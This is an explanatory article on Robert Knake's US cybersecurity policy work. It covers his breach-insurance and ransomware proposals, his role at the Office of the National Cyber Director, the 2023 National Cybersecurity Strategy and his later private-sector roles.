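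In an invented example, a chain of dental clinics holds 50,000 patient records, and Congress has set the sum at $200 a record. The chain needs 50,000 × $200 = $10 million of cover. If it deletes 20,000 records of former patients, it needs only $6 million. If its insurer puts the chance of losing all 50,000 records at 1% a year, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, and security measures that halve the risk would reduce it to $50,000. The chain can therefore lower its premium by keeping less data or by protecting it better.

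Knake's own numbers were far larger. He suggested about $1,000 of coverage per record, which he called a back-of-the-envelope figure, so a company holding 140 million records would need $140 billion.

Insurers probably could not sell this. Knake conceded that they could not yet measure either the risk or the quality of a company's security, but he was "quite confident" that they would learn once the law required it. He gave no evidence for this. A flaw in one popular program can also expose many clients in the same week, so insurers could have to pay many very large claims at once, which rarely happens with oil. A lower sum per record would make the scheme more practical but cover less of the harm.

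Knake was disappointed with ordinary cyber insurance, which he thought merely moved the cost of attacks from victims to insurers while enriching the criminals behind ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He proposed making companies insure against the full cost of attacks to society, so that insurers would have to insist on better security. He suggested the same for gas pipelines, whose owners would insure against the cost of a supply interruption. He also told the subcommittee that he would ban ransom payments, because the criminals were using the money to build bigger teams and attack bigger targets.

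### Artificial intelligence in the 2019 testimony

Knake warned that new technology could wipe out the defenders' gains, because he expected attackers to adopt the next advances faster than defenders would. He thought AI had so far favoured defenders, mainly because machine-learning software could recognise malicious programs that nobody had seen before. Knake had professional ties to Cylance, which sold this kind of software.

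His main example was deepfakes, recordings in which AI imitates a person's voice or face. Companies had trained their finance staff to distrust emails in which the boss demands an urgent payment. Knake asked what would happen if the boss also seemed to call and confirm the request in her voice. Early deepfakes needed hours of recordings, which usually existed only for public figures, but the amount needed was falling quickly, so criminals would soon be able to imitate ordinary managers. He doubted that detection software would solve the problem, because forgers can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. People would no longer be able to rely on "believing what we see and hear".

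He wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, to work much more closely with social media companies to counter deepfakes. But he thought the government's main job in AI was to make sure the United States led the field. He was usually sceptical of calls for a new Manhattan Project, but he thought basic research in AI justified one because he expected Silicon Valley to lose a race against the Chinese state if it competed alone.

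Another witness, Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University, discussed AI that finds flaws in software, which Knake did not. Buchanan could imagine hackers automating the search for flaws, though he had not yet seen it happen, and he thought AI could also help defenders find flaws first. In November 2026, business groups pressing Congress to renew the information-sharing law pointed out that hackers now have such tools. An attacker who has found a flaw must still complete the other steps of the kill chain without being noticed, which gives defenders some protection. But if AI speeds up those steps too, defenders will have less time to notice the attacker.

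## What did Knake do as Deputy National Cyber Director, and afterwards?

Knake returned to the White House in February 2022 to join the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress had created in January 2021 to coordinate US cybersecurity strategy and spending. The Trump administration had abolished the post of White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2018. Legislators wanted a permanent, Senate-confirmed official whom they could call to testify, which NSC staff rarely do.

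The proposal came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published its report in March 2020. Mark Montgomery, its executive director, told Lawfare that its members included legislators from both parties, the director of the FBI and the chief executive of Southern Company, a power utility. James Langevin, the congressman who had questioned Knake in 2017 about secret threat data and breach investigations, was also a member.

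The law makes the National Cyber Director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy. The director reviews agencies' planned cybersecurity spending and tells them and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) whether it fits the national strategy. But the director cannot run an FBI investigation, direct a military or intelligence operation, or take over another agency's powers. If an agency ignores the director's advice, the director can only take the dispute to OMB or the president. The Daily Herald later described the director as having "broad oversight but limited power".

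### Knake's titles

Knake was Deputy National Cyber Director for Strategy and Budget, and Paladin Capital Group calls him the first to hold that post. The Institute for Security and Technology's biography calls him "the first Deputy National Cyber Director", which is misleading because Chris DeRusha was already a deputy, for federal cybersecurity, when the White House announced Knake and a third deputy, Neal Higgins, on May 10, 2022. The same announcement named Kemba Walden, a lawyer from Microsoft, as the first Principal Deputy, the second-ranking post.

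Knake probably served twice as acting principal deputy, that second-ranking post. The title page of his April 2022 statement to Congress, *Testimony of Robert K. Knake*, adds "Acting Deputy National Cyber Director" to his usual title. He was already a deputy, so this must refer to the post that Walden had not yet taken up. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce event biography lists him as Acting Principal Deputy. It has no date, but according to The Record, he was at a Chamber event in March 2023, when the post was open because Walden was acting director. The first acting period probably ended when Walden arrived in about June 2022. The second probably ran from February 2023, when Chris Inglis stepped down as director, until Knake left in June.

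### The 2022 testimony

Knake testified to a House subcommittee on April 6, 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Much of his statement described the warnings and exercises the government was using to prepare companies for Russian attacks. He also described several reviews under way at the ONCD.

The ONCD was checking whether the agencies responsible for particular industries, such as the Energy Department for power and the Treasury for banks, had enough staff, money and legal authority to help companies defend themselves. It was considering a pilot programme. It was also looking for better ways to collect threat intelligence and share it with companies, which Knake had wanted since he proposed a classified network.

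Another review covered the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Knake cited the Section 9 list and told the subcommittee that the ONCD was now studying "tailored obligations" for such companies as well as extra help. Such obligations would make the list, which had carried no security requirements, a basis for regulation.

He also thanked the committee for its work on a new law requiring infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. He had opposed mandatory disclosure in 2017, but the testimony is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because he was speaking for the administration.

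### The Log4j review

Knake had promoted the idea of a cyber NTSB, and the Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest the government had come to creating one. Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, and its members, including Inglis and Walden, came from government and industry. Knake was not a member, but he told Congress that he was "actively engaged" in its first review.

That review dealt with Log4j, free software that other programs use to record events. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Programmers had built Log4j into so many products that companies often did not know they were using it. The board reported in July 2022 that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw.

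Log4j was an easy first case in one respect, because anyone could study the code and the board did not need a hacked company to open its files. The board could not compel evidence, so a company with something to hide could refuse to cooperate. Even so, its 2024 report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which relied on voluntary cooperation, called the company's security culture inadequate. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

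### The first budget priorities

In July 2022 the ONCD and OMB jointly sent agencies a list of cybersecurity priorities for their 2024 budget requests. They told agencies to improve the defence of their own networks, work more closely with infrastructure companies, and invest in longer-term needs such as the workforce. Agencies responsible for an industry had to request enough money for that work. Knake had described a review of the same work to Congress in April.

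The Institute for Security and Technology credits Knake with leading work on these priorities, while Paladin Capital Group, announcing his hiring, wrote that he "helped create" them. A leading role is plausible, since his title included the budget, but Inglis and the director of OMB signed the memorandum. The priorities gave the ONCD a way to influence agencies it could not command, although Congress decided how much those agencies could spend.

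### The National Cybersecurity Strategy

Biden released the National Cybersecurity Strategy on March 2, 2023. According to The Record, Knake oversaw it day to day and was good at settling differences among the many agencies that negotiated the text. Inglis had led the office for most of the drafting, and Walden was acting director when the strategy came out. Anne Neuberger's staff at the NSC had already been working with agencies on mandatory rules for particular industries. Some of the strategy's ideas were older. The Solarium Commission had recommended in 2020 that companies selling finished products be liable for harm from known flaws they had left unfixed, and Knake had argued for liability for device makers in 2019.

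The strategy moved responsibility for security from individuals, small businesses and local governments to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. The maker of a commercial program, for example, can fix a flaw once for all its customers, who cannot inspect the code themselves. But software contracts usually release the maker from liability for the damage a flaw causes.

Suppose fixing a flaw before release would cost the maker $1 million, and leaving it would cost 10,000 customers an average of $500 each. The customers lose $5 million, but a maker protected by its contract saves $1 million by doing nothing. Competition may not correct this, because buyers often cannot tell which program is safer.

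Biden's strategy therefore called for a law to stop software makers with market power from using contracts to escape all liability. The law would also set higher standards for software in high-risk uses and protect companies from lawsuits if they followed good development practices. The company that sold the finished product would be responsible, not the volunteers who wrote a free component such as Log4j.

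The White House described its other main shift as rewarding long-term investment in security. But for infrastructure companies, the bigger change was the greater use of regulation, as Obama's 2013 order had relied mainly on voluntary standards. Agencies would use their existing powers to set minimum requirements, and the administration would ask Congress to fill the gaps. The Transportation Security Administration had already issued binding rules for pipelines after a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages in May 2021.

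Existing powers proved a weak basis for regulating cybersecurity at water systems. The day after the strategy came out, the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected public water systems. Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to require this, and the strategy could not grant it. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water industry groups joined them. A federal court put the policy on hold, and the agency withdrew it that October.

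### Objections to the rules

Companies complained that different agencies already asked them for the same things in different forms. The strategy promised to harmonise the rules, and later in 2023 the ONCD asked for comments on how to do it. R Street's *Decoding Organizations’ Responses to U.S. Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Efforts with Data Science* (2024) found that most of the organisations that replied preferred collaborative rules for each sector to a single set of rules for everyone. That preference was fairly close to the strategy, which already relied mainly on sector regulators. But separate rules for each sector cause much of the duplication, because a company that runs both pipelines and power plants answers to several regulators.

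The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, tried to measure the duplication by using language-analysis software to compare 304 federal cybersecurity regulations. It classed 232 of them, or 76%, as duplicating rules at another agency. It also reported that only three of 22 agencies accepted documents prepared for another agency, and that compliance took about 40% of companies' cybersecurity budgets. The 76% and 40% figures probably overstate the waste, because two similar rules may apply to different companies and some compliance spending pays for protection that a company needs anyway. The finding about documents is more persuasive, because writing the same report twice adds no protection.

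The alliance made a better argument in *Why Cyber Regulatory Harmonization Won't Work*. Making rules consistent does not make them effective, so the government should first find out whether they improve security. Columbia SIPA's *Comments on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023) came close to this view, although it supported regulation. It agreed with the strategy that markets had failed to deliver security, but said the government and outside researchers still had "substantial homework" to do before they could target the rules well.

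Knake had partly anticipated this objection. At the March 2023 Chamber event, he called the strategy "the 1.0 version" and promised that the government would track whether each activity worked and change course if it did not. This approach is sensible when nobody knows which rules work, but it requires reliable data on breaches, and Knake had complained in 2019 that companies were hiding breaches.

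Software liability is harder to prove because all large programs contain flaws, so a court cannot treat every flaw as negligence. The proposed protection for companies that follow good practices addresses this problem, but it could also protect a company that completes the paperwork and still ships dangerous code. Congress had not passed a software liability law by the time Biden left office.

### Departure

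Knake's last day was June 15, 2023, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. His family lived in Maine, and he had been commuting to Washington every week. He left while the ONCD was still writing the strategy's implementation plan, which the White House published in July.

James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called Knake's departure "a real loss" and Knake "one of the main reasons the cyber strategy turned out so well". Montgomery, by then at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also called it "a real loss", because he considered Knake's relationships with the agencies key to getting the unfinished plan approved. Jake Braun, an adviser who had joined in May from the Department of Homeland Security, took over much of Knake's work, including carrying out the strategy, but not his title.

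### What remains of the strategy in 2026

The ONCD still exists, but the Trump administration issued its own strategy in March 2026. Sean Cairncross, who became director in August 2025, had told a conference that the administration was focused on imposing costs on adversaries. Knake had doubted that this approach would achieve much.

The effort to hold software makers responsible has lost ground. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden ordered a system in which federal suppliers would submit evidence that they developed their software securely. Trump removed that requirement in June.

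The ONCD now favours cooperation on water systems. Geller (2026) reported in *White House sees water cybersecurity partnership in Texas as national blueprint* that the office presented a partnership in Texas as a national model. But regulation continues elsewhere. In November, Lee, Sattineni and Healey (2026) reported in *SIPA Cyber Regulations Watch* that US regulators were tightening oversight of telecommunications and Internet-connected devices.

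Artificial intelligence has become a large part of the office's work. In April 2026 the White House asked it to coordinate the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In November, Geller (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was leaving the government after losing favour in clashes with other officials over AI security.

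### Private work since 2023

Knake has since worked mainly for companies that sell cybersecurity or invest in it. Most of his biographies are undated, so the order of his jobs is uncertain. Auburn University's McCrary Institute lists him as head of strategy at ActZero, while The Org, a business directory, lists that as a past job.

| Organisation | What it does | Knake's role | When |
|---|---|---|---|
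| ActZero | Monitors customers' networks and responds to attacks | Head of strategy | After June 2023; apparently ended |
| Orkestrel | Cybersecurity consultancy | Principal | Before joining the ONCD, and again by 2026 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Think tank | Senior adjunct policy adviser | By 2026 |
| Paladin Capital Group | Invests in cybersecurity and AI companies | Strategic adviser | After June 2023 |
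| SecurityScorecard | Rates the security of companies | Adviser | Undated |

Knake therefore has a commercial interest in the policies he discusses, because stricter security rules create customers for such firms. He supported regulation long before he took these jobs, although he was also advising security companies when he argued for it before Congress in 2019. His fellow advisers at Paladin include Clarke, Inglis, Langevin and Montgomery, so several of the people best placed to judge his government work now have a business connection with him.

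### Ransomware and AI

In April 2026 Knake and Sezaneh Seymour published *To Fight Ransomware, Turn to Incident Response Professionals* with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The British government was considering a ban on ransom payments by public bodies and owners of critical infrastructure. Other victims would have to report that they intended to pay, then wait while officials decided whether to block the payment. Knake had favoured a ban in 2019, but he and Seymour took no position on one in the paper.

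They expected criminals to turn to the businesses that could still pay. Their example was a local grocer who cannot take card payments after an attack. The grocer would have to wait for the government's answer without knowing when it would come, obtain cryptocurrency, and risk breaking sanctions law even after getting approval.

Knake and Seymour proposed two routes to paying a ransom. In the first, the victim would hire a government-accredited incident responder, a specialist in containing attacks and restoring systems. After reporting the attack, the victim could pay without waiting for a government review, unless the recipient was under sanctions. The responder would look for alternatives to paying and, if there were none, negotiate a lower ransom. It might also have to give the government anonymised data on attacks. In the second, victims without an accredited responder would still need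 a government review, but officials would have to answer within 72 hours.

The plan would help a large company more than the grocer, who is unlikely to have a responder ready and may not survive three days without card payments. Responders also work for the victim, who usually wants to reopen quickly, while the government wants to cut off the criminals' income. Knake and Seymour accepted that accreditation would need audits and the power to expel bad firms, and that it might reduce competition and raise prices. They gave no figures on whether victims with professional help pay less often, the evidence the proposal most needs. Accreditation would also bring business to firms like those Knake has worked for. RUSI's biography of Knake mentions his position at Orkestrel but not Paladin.

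Knake does not seem to have published an argument about AI and cyber attacks since he left the White House. *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Tang, Saade and Kelly, 2024) addressed the subject for the Institute for Security and Technology, but Knake did not co-write it. He did discuss the subject in *Episode 9* (2026), a podcast interview released on January 14, where the chapter on AI takes up about three minutes of more than two and three-quarter hours. The podcast's notes list the topics but don't summarise his answers, so his 2019 testimony remains the fullest written account of his views on AI.
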